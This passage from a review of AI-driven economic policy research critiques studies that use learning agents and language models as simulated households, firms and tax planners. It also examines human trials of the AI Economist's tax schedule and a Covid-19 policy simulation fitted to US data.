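Rawat reviews RICE-N, a climate simulation that lets governments bargain as well as compete. Its agents are regions of the world that choose how much to save, how far to cut emissions and what tariffs to charge. Under one set of rules, pairs of regions make each other offers. Under another, regions can join a club that requires a minimum level of emission cuts and whose members charge tariffs on outsiders. Both sets of rules reduced warming with a small loss of output, and the club stayed together without a central authority. The researchers caution that a uniform tariff could in effect impose a carbon tax on poorer regions. They also do not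 claim that the regions reach any particular equilibrium.

### Policies aimed at firms

Researchers can also add learning firms to an existing agent-based model by replacing some of its fixed rules. Rawat describes how Brusatin and colleagues (2024) did this in a model with 1,000 worker households, 100 firms that make consumer goods, 20 that make machines, and a bank. They replaced between one and all of the consumer-goods firms with learners. Each learner adjusts its price and production based on how its price and unsold stock compare with the market. Its reward is profit relative to its assets, with a penalty for bankruptcy.

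The firms learned three ways to make money, depending on how strong competition was and how many other firms were learning. Total output always rose with the number of learning firms, although it sometimes became less stable. When each firm learned separately, the firms split into groups with different strategies, and their market power and profits increased. This is a reason to be careful with economies like Curry's, in which all firms share one network.

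The model does not yet test a policy, since no planner learns and the households and bank follow fixed rules. The approach is practical because a regulator could keep a familiar model and make only the firms adaptive, for example to see whether a limit on price rises changes which strategies are profitable. The results would not account for changes in how households shop or how the bank lends.

In *Margin Play*, Leitão Filho, Lima and colleagues (2026) study whether opening new offshore oil fields near the Amazon would benefit Maranhão, the Brazilian state with the lowest Human Development Index score. Their six agents are the state government, the federal government, the oil company Petrobras, the petroleum regulator, the environmental regulator and the local communities. Each has its own reward. Petrobras is rewarded for profit, for example, while the environmental regulator loses reward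 when damage builds up. An episode covers 30 years in two-year steps, and the team trained the agents for 10,000 episodes in each of six scenarios.

| Scenario | Welfare | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|
| Low production and low oil price | 1.681 | 0.053 |
| Reference | 1.676 | 0.076 |
| High production and high oil price | 1.687 | 0.152 |
| Reference, with an unstable and falling price | 1.676 | 0.075 |
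| Reference, without the law that reserves royalties for education and health | 1.787 | 0.054 |
| "MA-Próspero" | 1.969 | 0.048 |

The main result is a 17.5% gain in welfare under MA-Próspero. The researchers imposed six changes together, and the agents adapted to them rather than learning the policies themselves. The changes were higher royalties, fewer accidents, more revenue reserved for social spending, stronger public institutions from the start, more secure land rights, and a steadier, rising oil price. The oil price is not a policy, because Maranhão does not control the world price, and the researchers halved the accident rate by assumption.

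Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the six changes one at a time, though they plan to. They still attribute the gain to interaction between the changes, and they list among their validated findings that a combination works better than separate measures. Their results suggest that one part of the package may be harmful, because removing the existing rule on royalties raised welfare by 6.6%, while MA-Próspero reserves even more revenue than that rule does. They explain that the rule limits the state government's choices and that the law has aims their welfare measure leaves out.

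Under MA-Próspero, the simulated Petrobras earns a slightly negative return. The simulated company can invest less but cannot leave, whereas a real company might decline to bid for the fields.

The biggest gap is that the study doesn't show whether Maranhão would be better off leaving the oil in the ground, the question it set out to answer, because every scenario includes drilling. The welfare measure also hardly responds to oil. It changes by less than half a percent between the low and high scenarios, even though maximum production more than doubles and the oil price rises from $50 to $90 a barrel.

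## Using language models as the people or the government

The agents in the AI Economist start with no knowledge of work, money or taxes, and they need millions of attempts to learn about them. Some researchers replace them with large language models, programs such as GPT-4o that are trained on a huge body of writing to continue text. That writing includes many accounts of how people work, save and argue about tax, so a language model's first decision is often sensible. It can play the workers, the government or both. Its network stays fixed during the simulation. It learns only from its prompt, the text it receives before each decision, which includes the results of earlier decisions.

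### The LLM Economist

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses language models as both the planner and its 100 workers. All of them run on Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta. Each worker has a fixed skill, drawn from a curve fitted to incomes in the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey, and chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. The planner taxes each worker's income, which is skill times hours, and pays the revenue back in equal shares. Workers don't trade, so this economy is closer to the AI Economist's one-step economy than to Gather-Trade-Build.

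Each worker's prompt contains a persona, a short biography that a language model wrote from population statistics. One persona is a 32-year-old startup founder who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. Another is a 45-year-old teacher who wants the wealthy to pay more. In one version of the economy, the persona enters the worker's utility:

u = (z^(1−η) − 1) / (1−η) − ψ × hours^δ − (1 − s) × φ

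Here z is income after tax and redistribution, and η, ψ and δ are constants. The language model, speaking for the persona, decides whether the taxes are satisfactory. If they are, s is 1; otherwise s is 0 and the worker loses the penalty φ. The other version leaves out the last term.

The workers need less judgement because the simulator gives them feedback on how their last change of hours affected their utility. One example prompt even includes the conclusion that the worker should work more than 10 hours. When there is no satisfaction term, the language model mostly carries out a simple search, and its knowledge of people hardly matters.

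The planner sets rates once per tax year of 128 steps, while the workers can change their hours at every step. Each year, the planner receives the spread of incomes and utilities, recent welfare and the best schedule so far, then changes each bracket's rate by up to 20 percentage points. It does this about 23 times in a run of 3,000 steps. The AI Economist's planner needed about ten million tax years, though in a much harder economy.

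Karten and colleagues measured how close different set-ups came to the best achievable welfare:

| What they changed | Share of best welfare |
|---|---|
| Tax year of 8 steps | 62% |
| Tax year of 128 steps | 90% |
| Tax year of 256 steps | 90% |
| Prompt tells the planner to explore, then keep the best schedule | 85% |
| Prompt without the instruction to explore | 78% |
| Prompt without the instruction to keep the best schedule | 63% |
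| Llama 3.1 | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 98% |

The first three rows again show the timing problem from two-level learning. The prompt results are more worrying, because removing one instruction lowered welfare by 22 points, more than the planner's lead over the Saez tax in the AI Economist.

### The comparison with Saez

The paper's abstract reports that the planner's tax schedule achieves higher welfare than the Saez tax, but in its results the Saez schedule does better. With seven brackets and satisfaction judgements, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over the US schedule, while the Saez schedule raised it by 114%. The Saez schedule also produced higher welfare in an economy with three brackets and no satisfaction term.

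The "Saez" label is misleading in the seven-bracket case because Karten and colleagues started from the planner's own schedule, varied the rates on a grid and kept the best result. This is close to a direct search over fixed rates, which would have been a demanding baseline for the AI Economist. The search improved welfare by about 10%, so the planner had not found its best rule, as it would have to in a Stackelberg equilibrium. However, the search needed the planner's schedule as a starting point.

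The 93% gain also depends on the penalty for dissatisfaction. The team set the penalty so that a worker's utility halves when the tax schedule is one bracket away from what the persona wants. Satisfying that worker then doubles their utility without any change in income or hours. If the planner turned most workers from dissatisfied to satisfied, that alone could explain nearly all of the gain. In one example, the penalty lowered a worker's utility by about 30,000 at the start and by almost nothing at the end. The gain may therefore come more from pleasing the personas than from redistributing income.

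### Two workers with a known answer

The best evidence that language models can solve the two-level problem comes from a tiny economy. For *Simulating Tax Policy*, a Princeton thesis that contributed to the LLM Economist, Kleiner (2025) wrote a program that tries every combination of two tax rates and two workers' hours, with 11 options for each and 14,641 combinations in total. The best combination was a 100% rate in the lower bracket and 0% in the upper one, with both workers at 60 hours.

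The language models came close to this answer, although the workers often chose 65 hours. That may not be a mistake, because the program tried only multiples of ten and so did not compare 65 with 60.

Every extra worker multiplies the number of combinations by 11, which rules out this check for 100 workers. For the larger economy, Karten and colleagues report that utilities stop changing within about 120 steps of a new tax. This shows that the workers have settled, but possibly on the wrong hours. Exploitability would be easy to measure here, because each worker makes only one choice and a researcher could calculate the utility of every number of hours from 0 to 100.

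In Kleiner's runs with 100 workers, the learned taxes beat the Saez tax. But the Saez formula used published elasticities for American taxpayers, which may not match those of the simulated workers. In Gather-Trade-Build, the choice of elasticity made a large difference to the Saez tax. Each combination of tax system and skill distribution also had only one run.

The welfare score is also flawed, because one idle worker could outweigh everyone else. The score divides each worker's utility by their pre-tax income, counting any income below 1 as 1, and adds up the results. A worker who earns 50,000 and has a utility of 45,000 adds 0.9. If that worker quits and lives on a rebate of 10,000, their utility is 10,000 and their income counts as 1, so they add 10,000. Kleiner describes the score as the AI Economist's, but the AI Economist's weights add up to 1, so its score is an average and this worker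 would lower it.

A planner could exploit the flaw by taxing low incomes so heavily that some people stop working. The learned schedules did set high rates in the lowest bracket, which covered incomes up to $90,000. Plotting the hours of the lowest-paid workers would show whether any of them stopped working.

### Electing the planner

Both projects also let the workers choose the planner. In the LLM Economist, candidates publish a tax plan and the workers vote once a year. With three workers, two kept electing each other and held their utilities at around 8,000, while the third's was about 25% lower. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell depending on who was in charge. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's introduction that elections stabilise long-run outcomes.

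The majority exploited the minority without being programmed to, but language models have seen many descriptions of majorities doing so, and three workers dividing tax revenue is the textbook example. In Kleiner's version, the winner can ignore the plan it campaigned on, and no arrangement, with or without elections, was best for both skill distributions.

### A language model that only governs

A language model doesn't need to behave like a worker if it is used as the planner over ordinary learning agents. In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave the planner a description of the game and a list of its past choices and their results, then asked it for the next choice. After each choice, the agents trained until they had adapted. Because every choice requires this full retraining, a planner that needs few attempts saves a lot of computing.

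They used three games. Harvest is much like the apple-picking game of Zhang and colleagues, with seven agents and a tax on the harvest. In Clean Up, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, and the planner can pay agents to do it. The third is a version of Yang and colleagues' lever game in which the lever that opens the door changes between episodes. The table shows the reported steps converted into attempts by the planner. The simple search usually repeats its best choice so far and sometimes tries a random one.

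| Planner | Harvest: attempts | Harvest: score | Clean Up: attempts | Clean Up: score | Levers: attempts | Levers: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 46.4 | 30 | 35.6 | 6 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17 | 44.4 | 30 | 39.2 | 7 | 24.4 |
| AI Economist | 984 | 44.7 | 822 | 43.9 | 1,010 | 23.5 |
| Simple search | 587 | 44.0 | 668 | 38.2 | 968 | 24.0 |

The language models needed far fewer attempts, and in two of the games they scored about as well as the AI Economist's method. In Clean Up they did worse. The best reward for cleaning was high, around 2.75, but Gemini tended to stop near 2.0. Gasztowtt and colleagues found that the models avoided extreme values and got stuck making small changes to earlier choices. This may also be why a grid search could still improve the schedule in the LLM Economist.

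Part of the saving comes from knowledge the models already had. Both models did worse in all three games when the prompt was only a request for numbers that maximise an unnamed function, with no description of the game.

Gasztowtt and colleagues also replaced everything the AI Economist's planner observes in Gather-Trade-Build with a constant, and its performance did not change. This suggests that a fixed tax schedule works about as well there as one that responds to events from year to year, though a test with three runs could easily miss a moderate difference. The test also doesn't show how a language model would do in Gather-Trade-Build, which was not one of the three games.

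### Households that use both methods

*Think, Speak, Decide* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of agent in a system called LAMP, using TaxAI. A reinforcement learning network still chooses each household's savings and working hours, but its inputs include a numerical summary of text written by a language model. The language model writes news about the economy at fixed dates and whenever output, welfare or inequality changes sharply. It then interprets the news for each household and drafts that household's public statement. Households read each other's statements and estimate how rich the others are and how far to trust them.

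| How households decide | Average reward |
|---|---|
| LAMP | 8.52 |
| Fixed economic rule | 7.60 |
| Language model that alternates reasoning and acting | 7.44 |
| At random | 6.53 |
| Language model with a plain prompt | 6.35 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 5.21 |

LAMP's headline gains are 63.5% over reinforcement learning and 34% over a language model alone. Both baselines did worse than households that acted at random, so beating them is not much of an achievement. LAMP's lead over the fixed rule, about 12%, is a better estimate of what it adds. Ma and colleagues also report higher social welfare, but in their results this equals the average reward multiplied by the number of years the economy lasts, so it adds no evidence beyond showing that an economy survived.

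Removing conversation between households from LAMP lowered the average reward by only 1%, while removing the long-term analysis of the economy lowered it by 38%. Without the store of successful past reasoning, the reward stayed nearly the same, but the economy broke down after 150 years instead of lasting the full 300. The government works as it does in TaxAI, so these experiments concern only the households and do not show that LAMP would lead to better taxes.

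### The same economy with both kinds of agent

If a policy does well with both reinforcement-learning agents and language models, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of either. Dizaji tried such a comparison in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*. Six agents, three experts and three novices, can build houses, trade them or trade building skill. One version extends Gather-Trade-Build. The other uses Concordia, a framework in which language models write the agents' intended actions and another model, the game master, generates the outcomes.

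The two versions gave different results. The learning agents built most, relative to trading, when the government counted their votes on how to spend tax revenue. When the government's goal was equality, the language models built most if it decided the spending itself. When its goal was productivity, they built most if each agent directed its own taxes.

These results do not show that the type of agent caused the difference. Dizaji measured building relative to trading in one version and the amount of building in the other, and ran each setting once. The learning agents also trained for 5,000 steps, while Zheng and colleagues trained theirs for a billion. A fair comparison would need the same measure in both versions, several runs of each setting, and agents that had finished learning.

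### What the written reasons are worth

Language-model agents can explain their choices in words, which a network trained from scratch cannot do. Karten and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it helps researchers catch a worker that has misread its tax bracket. But the explanations often refer to things that do not exist in the simulation. One founder complains that government spending is inefficient, although that government returns all its revenue to the workers. A household in LAMP resolves to invest in education, although it can only choose savings and working hours. Such remarks sound like ordinary opinions about the economy and may have little to do with why the agent chose a particular number.

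The same knowledge makes the planner's results harder to interpret. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Framework for Dynamic Macroeconomic Modeling Using Large Language Models* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) simulates 50 agents and a planner that sets tax rates and an inflation target. The planner's instructions include the Laffer curve (as tax rates rise, revenue first grows and then falls) and two standard rules of thumb about inflation and unemployment. After a simulated natural disaster, unemployment reached 20%, then fell to 10% as productivity recovered. When a planner's instructions include textbook theory, a simulated economy that matches the theory is not evidence for it.

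Leaving theory out of the prompt would not fully solve this, because Saez's formula was probably in the language model's training data. That is useful to a government that wants a good schedule quickly, but it is a problem for a researcher who wants an independent check on tax theory, since the planner may be recalling an answer instead of finding one. One test would be to build an economy where the standard answer is wrong, for example because high earners respond unusually strongly to tax, and see whether the planner departs from it.

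### Do these agents behave like people?

Most of these studies compare simulated agents with theory or with other simulated agents. Karten's workers do have incomes that closely match American ones when they all work 40 hours, but the team drew the workers' skills from a curve fitted to those incomes. The personas are less realistic because the team sampled traits such as age and occupation without their real correlations. A simulated population could have the right numbers of doctors and 25-year-olds but far too many 25-year-old doctors.

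Making simulated workers realistic can also conflict with making them good learners. Real people misunderstand taxes and stick to habits, so they may never reach a Stackelberg equilibrium. Kleiner wanted "noisily rational" workers, but told them in the final tenth of each run to choose only what gave the highest utility. This instruction makes an equilibrium easier to reach but the workers less like people.

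The largest recent attempt to ground such agents in data is S²-MAS, from the University of Hong Kong. According to *Persona Simulation Scales to 500 Million Households* (Voss, 2026), the team created 500 million personas from survey data, each with 36 characteristics such as income, debt and household size. They ran 12 million of them through 24 simulated months in just under four hours on 14 GPUs. Karten and colleagues' simulation of 1,000 workers took 20 seconds per step on eight GPUs, so 3,000 steps would take about 17 hours. S²-MAS is faster partly because it uses a much smaller model trained specifically on financial decisions. It also recorded only 24 million choices, two per household, so most of its 288 million monthly records seem to be bookkeeping.

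On 240,458 consumer-finance questions that the team had kept out of training, the model chose the recorded answer 74.55% of the time, more often than GPT-6 Astra and several other large models. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how predictable the answers were, because if three-quarters of people give the same answer to a question, a program that always picks that answer scores 75% without using any information about individuals. The model's F1 score, which penalises missing the less common answers, was only 38.37%. The model may therefore predict typical households well but unusual ones badly, and a tax planner needs to know about both.

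The test also covers single decisions, whereas tax design depends on how decisions change. A model could correctly predict that a nurse works 38 hours a week and still be wrong about what the nurse would do if the tax rate rose by ten points. In one S²-MAS experiment, raising simulated households' credit limits and purchase goals together increased their spending, with large differences by age and income. To check a response like this, researchers would need records of real households before and after a similar change.

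## Testing a learned policy on people and on real data

The most direct way to test a learned policy is to have people live under it, even if only in a game, and the AI Economist team tried this in 2020. In 2021, Trott and colleagues instead fitted a simulation of the Covid-19 pandemic to US records.

### A tax game for paid players

Zheng and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. About 300 people qualified by playing a version of Gather-Trade-Build without information about taxes. Groups of four then played four five-minute episodes, one each with no tax, the US schedule, the Saez tax and a learned schedule. The order was random because players improve with practice.

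Each player received $5 plus six cents per unit of utility, up to a maximum bonus of $10. A session took about half an hour and paid $11.26 on average, so the average bonus was about $1.57 per episode. A player who raised their utility by 10% in one episode would have earned about 16 cents more.

The team changed the game so that people could play it:

| | Simulated agents | People |
|---|---|---|
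| Trade | Yes | No |
| Actions that cost labour | Moving, gathering, trading, building | Building only, at a 50% higher cost |
| Steps per episode | 1,000 | 3,000, at ten per second |
| Bracket boundaries, in coins | 9, 39, 84, 160, 204, 510 | One third of these |
| Learned taxes | New rates every tax year | One fixed schedule |
| Advice | None | A count of how many more houses would still be worth building |

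The paper's text gives the labour needed to build a house as 15 units for people and 10 for agents, but its table of settings lists 2.1 for agents. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to work out the right scale first.

The most important change was that the team removed trade, because none of the trading interfaces it tried was easy enough to use. In the simulation, the planner beat the Saez tax partly by keeping the best builder buying wood and stone from the gatherers. Without trade, the economy is also closer to the one the Saez formula assumes, in which nobody's income depends on what other people buy. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the planner's main advantage also appears with people.

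Dividing the bracket boundaries by three was a reasonable adjustment, since people earned less than the agents and would otherwise rarely have reached the upper brackets. The learned schedule's high rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins then applied to incomes between 13 and 53 coins. But the team could only choose this factor after seeing how much people earned, so the paper's introductory claim that the schedule works on people "without additional recalibration" is slightly overstated.

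The team's selection process also favored the learned schedule. Several planners did at least as well as the baselines with simulated agents, and the team reports that those with more random tax rates transferred less well to people. This suggests that the team tried more than one planner on people before the main comparison. It did not select the Saez tax this way. It also used the Saez tax's average rates from the simulation, so the tax could no longer recompute rates from the players' own incomes.

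### Two batches with two measures

The team ran the experiment in two batches:

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Formed again after each episode | Same four people for all four episodes |
| Participants | 58 | 57 |
| Episodes played | 57 | 68 |
| Episodes kept | 51 | 60 |
| Measure reported | Equality times productivity | Inverse-income-weighted utility |
| Result for the learned schedule | Similar to the Saez tax and the US schedule, significantly better than no tax | Significantly better than all three rivals |

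The second result is stronger because a learned schedule beat the Saez tax among real people on a measure that counts both their money and their effort. But the team reports each measure for only one batch, so neither result has a replication. It would be easy to check whether the learned schedule also led on weighted utility in the first batch and on equality times productivity in the second.

The statistical tests are also weaker than they look. For the first batch, the team compared tax systems participant by participant. All four players in an episode share one score for equality times productivity, so the same episode can enter the test up to four times. For the second batch, the team compared whole groups, which is better, but the 68 episodes make only 17 groups. Some people also played in more than one group, since 57 participants were too few to fill 17 groups of four.

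Zheng and colleagues dropped every episode in which the four players together produced less than 1,000 coins, because some players had lost their connection or never moved. This removed 6 episodes from the first batch and 8 from the second. The rule is risky because players might also give up when a tax leaves them too little to work for, and dropping those episodes would remove evidence against that tax. They do not say how many of the 14 episodes came from each tax system. A safer rule would use the connection records and ignore the score.

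Some human players also blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the agents did not do. The team thinks the lack of trade partly explains this, because a player who cannot buy from or sell to a neighbour gains nothing from the neighbour's access to wood. Blocking made output vary a lot between episodes, which makes differences between taxes harder to detect. Training agents under the same rules as the people would have helped show whether the missing market or something about people caused the blocking.

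By contrast, on-screen advice like the kind players received makes people respond to a tax more like the simulated agents, which learned by trial and error how much building was worthwhile. Players could see how many more houses were worth building in the current tax year, and the exit survey asked whether they had built more than recommended. Real taxpayers have to work out for themselves whether an extra shift is worthwhile, and many misjudge it.

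The 2022 journal version doesn't mention the experiment. In its main text, Zheng and colleagues report no test with people and list collecting data on human behaviour as future work. By then they had changed the agents' starting places and trained the planner for longer, so the 2020 test is weak evidence about the newer taxes. It also didn't include a planner that changes its rates from year to year, the version that clearly beat the Saez tax in simulation.

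### A simulated pandemic

Trott and colleagues built a simulation that starts on 22 March 2020 and moves forward one day at a time. Each of the 51 state agents chooses one of ten levels of stringency, a measure of how strict its health rules are, and can change it at most once every 28 days. Every 90 days the federal planner sets a direct payment of $0 to $55 per person per day.

The infection model divides each state's population n into people who can still catch the disease (S), people who have it (I), people who have had it and people with a vaccination. Every day,

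new infections = β × S × I / n

where β is the transmission rate. One in 14 infected people stops being infected each day, and 2% of those die. Take a state of one million people with 900,000 still susceptible and 10,000 infected. At β = 0.1 there are 900 new infections a day and about 714 people leave the infected group, so the outbreak grows. At β = 0.07 there are only 630 new infections, so it shrinks.

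Stringency affects the model through β, which decreases linearly with the stringency 29 days earlier. The team chose 29 days because the correlation in the data was strongest at that delay. Each state has its own line, though the fitting procedure discourages large differences between states.

Stricter rules also increase unemployment. The increase depends on past changes in stringency, and the effect of each change fades over time. A state's daily output is $320.81 for each person at work plus any federal payments to its residents.

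The equation and the team's explanation differ on long lockdowns. In the equation, the extra unemployment from a new rule fades even if the rule stays in force, but Trott and colleagues write in their discussion that a given stringency level always leads to the same unemployment. A strategy trained on the equation would therefore be penalized less for a long lockdown than the explanation implies.

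The team fitted the model to data up to November 2020, adjusted its settings on data from December 2020 and kept the 2021 data for testing. The table shows how much of the variation in the real figures the model explains when the simulated states follow the rules the real states adopted.

| | 2020 | January to April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 80% | 54% |
| Covid-19 deaths | 39% | 35% |

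Few studies of learned policies include a test on later data, and this study's results are mixed. The model predicts unemployment fairly well but explains only about a third of the variation in deaths. The test also covers only the rules that states adopted, since no records exist for rules that nobody tried.

### What the learned strategies did

The learned state strategies were stricter than those of real governments at the start and relaxed sooner. Simulated deaths fell considerably, but average unemployment was higher. Federal welfare, a weighted average of a health score and an economic score, was 4.7% higher than under the real policies in the same simulation. Welfare also rose in 33 of the 51 states. Because the gain came from reducing deaths while unemployment increased, it depends on the part of the model that fits the data less well.

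The learned planner paid out only $35 billion on average, or roughly $100 per person, while the real government paid $630 billion, or roughly $1,900 per person. The difference follows almost directly from how the team defined welfare. A payment counts as extra output for the state that receives it, but the federal score then subtracts the cost of borrowing the money, which is at least as large, so payments can never raise the federal economic score. A real government might also send money so that people can pay their rent, but in this simulation everyone in a state is affected alike, and the federal score does not count that benefit.

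Federal payments help the planner only by making states stricter. If a state's output is a fraction x of its normal level, its economic score before rescaling is 2 − 1/x. A closure that cuts output from 90% to 80% of normal lowers the score by about 0.14. If federal payments add 10% of normal output, the same closure takes the state from 100% to 90% and lowers the score by about 0.11. The payment reduces the loss by about a fifth, so the state is more willing to accept the closure.

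The recommended spending depends on how the planner weighs health against the economy. When the team quadrupled the relative weight on health, payments rose more than a hundredfold, to $4.4 trillion, or about $13,000 per person, even though the model, the virus and the states' preferences stayed the same. If a government used this simulation to decide how much to pay, the answer would mostly reflect the government's own view of how to trade off jobs against lives.

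### Working out what governments wanted

To compare learned strategies with real ones, the team needed a goal for each government, and no government had published one as a formula. Trott and colleagues inferred the goals from what governments did:

1. Run the simulation with a state's real rules, with the loosest rules and with the strictest rules. Scale the scores so that the loosest rules give 0 for health and 1 for the economy, and the strictest give the reverse.
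2. Draw a curve through the three results, economy = (1 − health)^x, and treat it as the best the state could have done.
3. Find the weight on health for which the state's real result is the best point on the curve.

If a state's real rules score 0.6 for health and 0.7 for the economy, the curve has x = 0.39, and the real result is its best point when health has a weight of about 0.4 and the economy about 0.6. Quadrupling health's weight relative to the economy's would raise it from 0.4 to about 0.73. The method fails if the two real scores add up to less than 1, because the curve then bends inward and no weight makes the real result the best point.

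This method is generous to real governments in one way, since it judges each by the goal that best explains its own choices. A weight picked by the researchers could make almost any government look bad. But the method is also inconsistent, because it assumes that real governments did as well as they could, and the study then concludes that most of them could have done better. If they could have, the curve and the weights were wrong. For example, a governor who cared a great deal about health but chose badly would look like one who cared less.

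The learned strategies also had the benefit of hindsight, because they trained in a simulation fitted to nearly all of 2020. Real governors had to decide in March without knowing how the disease spread or when a vaccine would arrive. Trott and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the later data as a stand-in for scientific advice and past experience. But no adviser could have given such precise estimates at the time, so part of the 4.7% gain comes from knowing what would happen.

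### Strategies that people can read

The neural networks in Gather-Trade-Build are hard to interpret, so for the pandemic the team used a much simpler form of strategy, called log-linear. Each of the ten stringency levels gets a score:

score of level j = (sum over observations k of o_k × W_kj) + b_j

The probability of choosing a level is proportional to e raised to its score, so a level that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The observations o_k include infections, vaccinations, unemployment, current stringency and federal payments. All states share the weights W, but each has its own constants b, which show how strict it tends to be compared with other states under the same conditions.

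Readers can see how each input affects a learned strategy by looking at its weight. The strategies chose stricter levels as infections rose and looser ones as more people recovered or got vaccinated. They also became looser as time passed, whatever the state of the pandemic. This is sensible in a simulation where vaccines always arrive on 12 January 2021, but dangerous in a pandemic with a different timetable. Trott and colleagues suggest penalising the weight on time during training or removing the time observation altogether. They might not have noticed the problem if they had used a neural network.

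The weights still need careful interpretation. In this simulation, deaths are always exactly 2% of the number of people who have had the disease, so the two observations carry the same information. Training can split the weight between them in any way without changing what the strategy does. A small weight on deaths therefore doesn't show that the strategy hardly responds to them, because the effect may come through the weight on the number of people who have had the disease.

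### The sensitivity grid

A strategy that does well in a simulation may fail if the simulation is slightly wrong. Trott and colleagues tested for this with a sensitivity analysis:

1. Train all the strategies in the simulation as fitted, then stop training.
2. Multiply the effect of stringency on infections by a number between 0.85 and 1.15, and its effect on unemployment by a number between 0.5 and 1.5.
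3. Run the altered simulation with the real rules and payments, and record federal welfare.
4. Run it again with the learned strategies and compare.
5. Repeat for every combination of the two numbers.

The learned strategies did better in most combinations and lost their lead only where the changes were large. The procedure needs no new training, so any study of this kind could include it. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on the tax planner and found that a small change in how agents value money eliminated its lead.

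Two choices make the pandemic result look more robust than it is. First, the test varies infections by only 15% either way, though the model explains about a third of the variation in deaths. Second, the real rules stay the same in every combination. If infections had responded less to the rules, governors would have seen hospitals fill up and changed course. The learned strategies can adjust in this way because they observe infections every day, but the recorded decisions are fixed.

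The grid also varies only the size of two effects, so it cannot show whether the equations have the wrong form. For example, infections in this simulation never cross state lines, so a state that closes while its neighbours stay open gets the full benefit, whereas a real one would keep importing cases. Every combination in the grid contains this mistake, so a result could hold across the whole grid and still be wrong.

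Voluntary caution is another example. Many people stay at home when they hear that a disease is spreading, even if the law doesn't require it. If governments tighten the rules at the same time, the fitted slope attributes the whole fall in infections to the rules. Multiplying the slope by 0.85 corrects a small error of this kind. But if caution depends on the news rather than the rules, no multiplier will fix the error, because the equation has no term for caution.

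The 2% death rate is also outside the grid, even though the team used it to estimate how many people had been infected. In a state of one million people with 1,000 deaths, a 2% rate implies 50,000 infections. A 0.5% rate would imply 200,000, and the outbreak would slow much sooner without any new rules.

The best way to look for structural errors in a simulation is to build a second one with different assumptions, such as travel between states or voluntary caution, and run the same strategies in it without retraining. A strategy that does well in both is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. This method can only test the alternatives that researchers think of.

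### Later experiments with people

Since 2020, most tests of learned rules on people have used small group games. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) tests a planner, trained entirely in simulation, that recommends which group members should be connected to one another. In paid groups of 16 people, the cooperation rate at the end of the game was 77.7% with the planner and 42.8% when the connections never changed.

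*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test, with 4,952 participants in several experiments. Four players share a pool of 200 units. In each round, a planner hands out units from the pool, and each player decides how many to return and keeps the rest. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool cannot exceed 200 units, and the game ends if the pool runs out.

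Simple rules work badly in this game. When the planner divides the resource equally, players can keep everything they receive and rely on the others, and only 5% of games lasted all 40 rounds. If the planner instead pays players in proportion to what they last returned, anyone who returns nothing gets nothing and can never rejoin. Under that rule 60% of games lasted all 40 rounds, but none of them still had all four players taking part at the end.

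As in their voting experiments, Koster and colleagues trained the planner on virtual players, neural networks that had learned to imitate people from several hundred earlier games. This time the planner's goal was to maximise the total that players kept. In games with new groups of people, players kept about 150% more in total under the planner than under the proportional rule, and the Gini index was just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4. The planner usually cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to draw them back.

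The team then wrote a simple rule that copied the planner's main pattern of sharing more equally when the pool was full. With R units in the pool, the rule divides a fraction (R/200)^22 of them equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned. The equal part is about a third at 190 units, about a tenth at 180, and almost nothing at 100. People earned about as much under this rule as under the planner, and more equally. They later earned more under a retrained planner than under the rule, but again less equally.

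The pandemic team got a readable policy by restricting its strategies to a simple form before training. Koster and colleagues instead trained a complex planner and then looked for a simple rule that did the same job. Their approach lets researchers measure how much performance is lost by using the simple rule.

Players said they preferred the simple rule to the retrained planner and found it fairer and easier to understand. The instructions probably contributed, because players under the simple rule read an explanation of how it worked, while players under the planner read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. A fairer comparison would also describe how the planner typically behaves.

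These experiments also tested the virtual players. The networks predicted how real groups would fare under the simple rule, although they had not been trained on data from it. The pandemic study could not include such a test, because nobody could put the United States through the learned rules. However, the prediction did not go far beyond the training data, which came from people playing under various mixtures of equal and proportional shares. The simple rule is also a mixture of the two.

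A further experiment tested whether the planner's success would last when groups played three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner but fell under the proportional rule. All the participants came from Britain and the United States, and the team collected no information on their age, sex or income, so it could not tell whether the planner worked better for some people than for others.

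None of these later experiments tested an income tax, and applying the method to one would be difficult. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that researchers need good models of people to train a planner, but can only learn how people behave under the planner's rules once the planner exists. In a game, researchers can repeat the process several times, collecting new data under each improved rule. A tax authority could train virtual taxpayers on its own records, but those records cover only the taxes it has already tried, and each new round of data would take at least a year. Models that imitate people also miss sudden shifts in group behaviour, such as the jump in telephone ownership once enough people have one.

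## Judging whether the simulation says anything about a real economy

Nobody can test several taxes on a whole country, so the case for a tax policy learned in simulation depends on whether simulated people respond to taxes as real people would.

### Does the method escape the Lucas critique?

The first advantage that Zheng and colleagues list for the AI Economist is that it is immune to the Lucas critique, because its agents learn new behaviour whenever the planner changes the rules. This relearning addresses a real problem, and one of Lucas's own examples gives an idea of its size.

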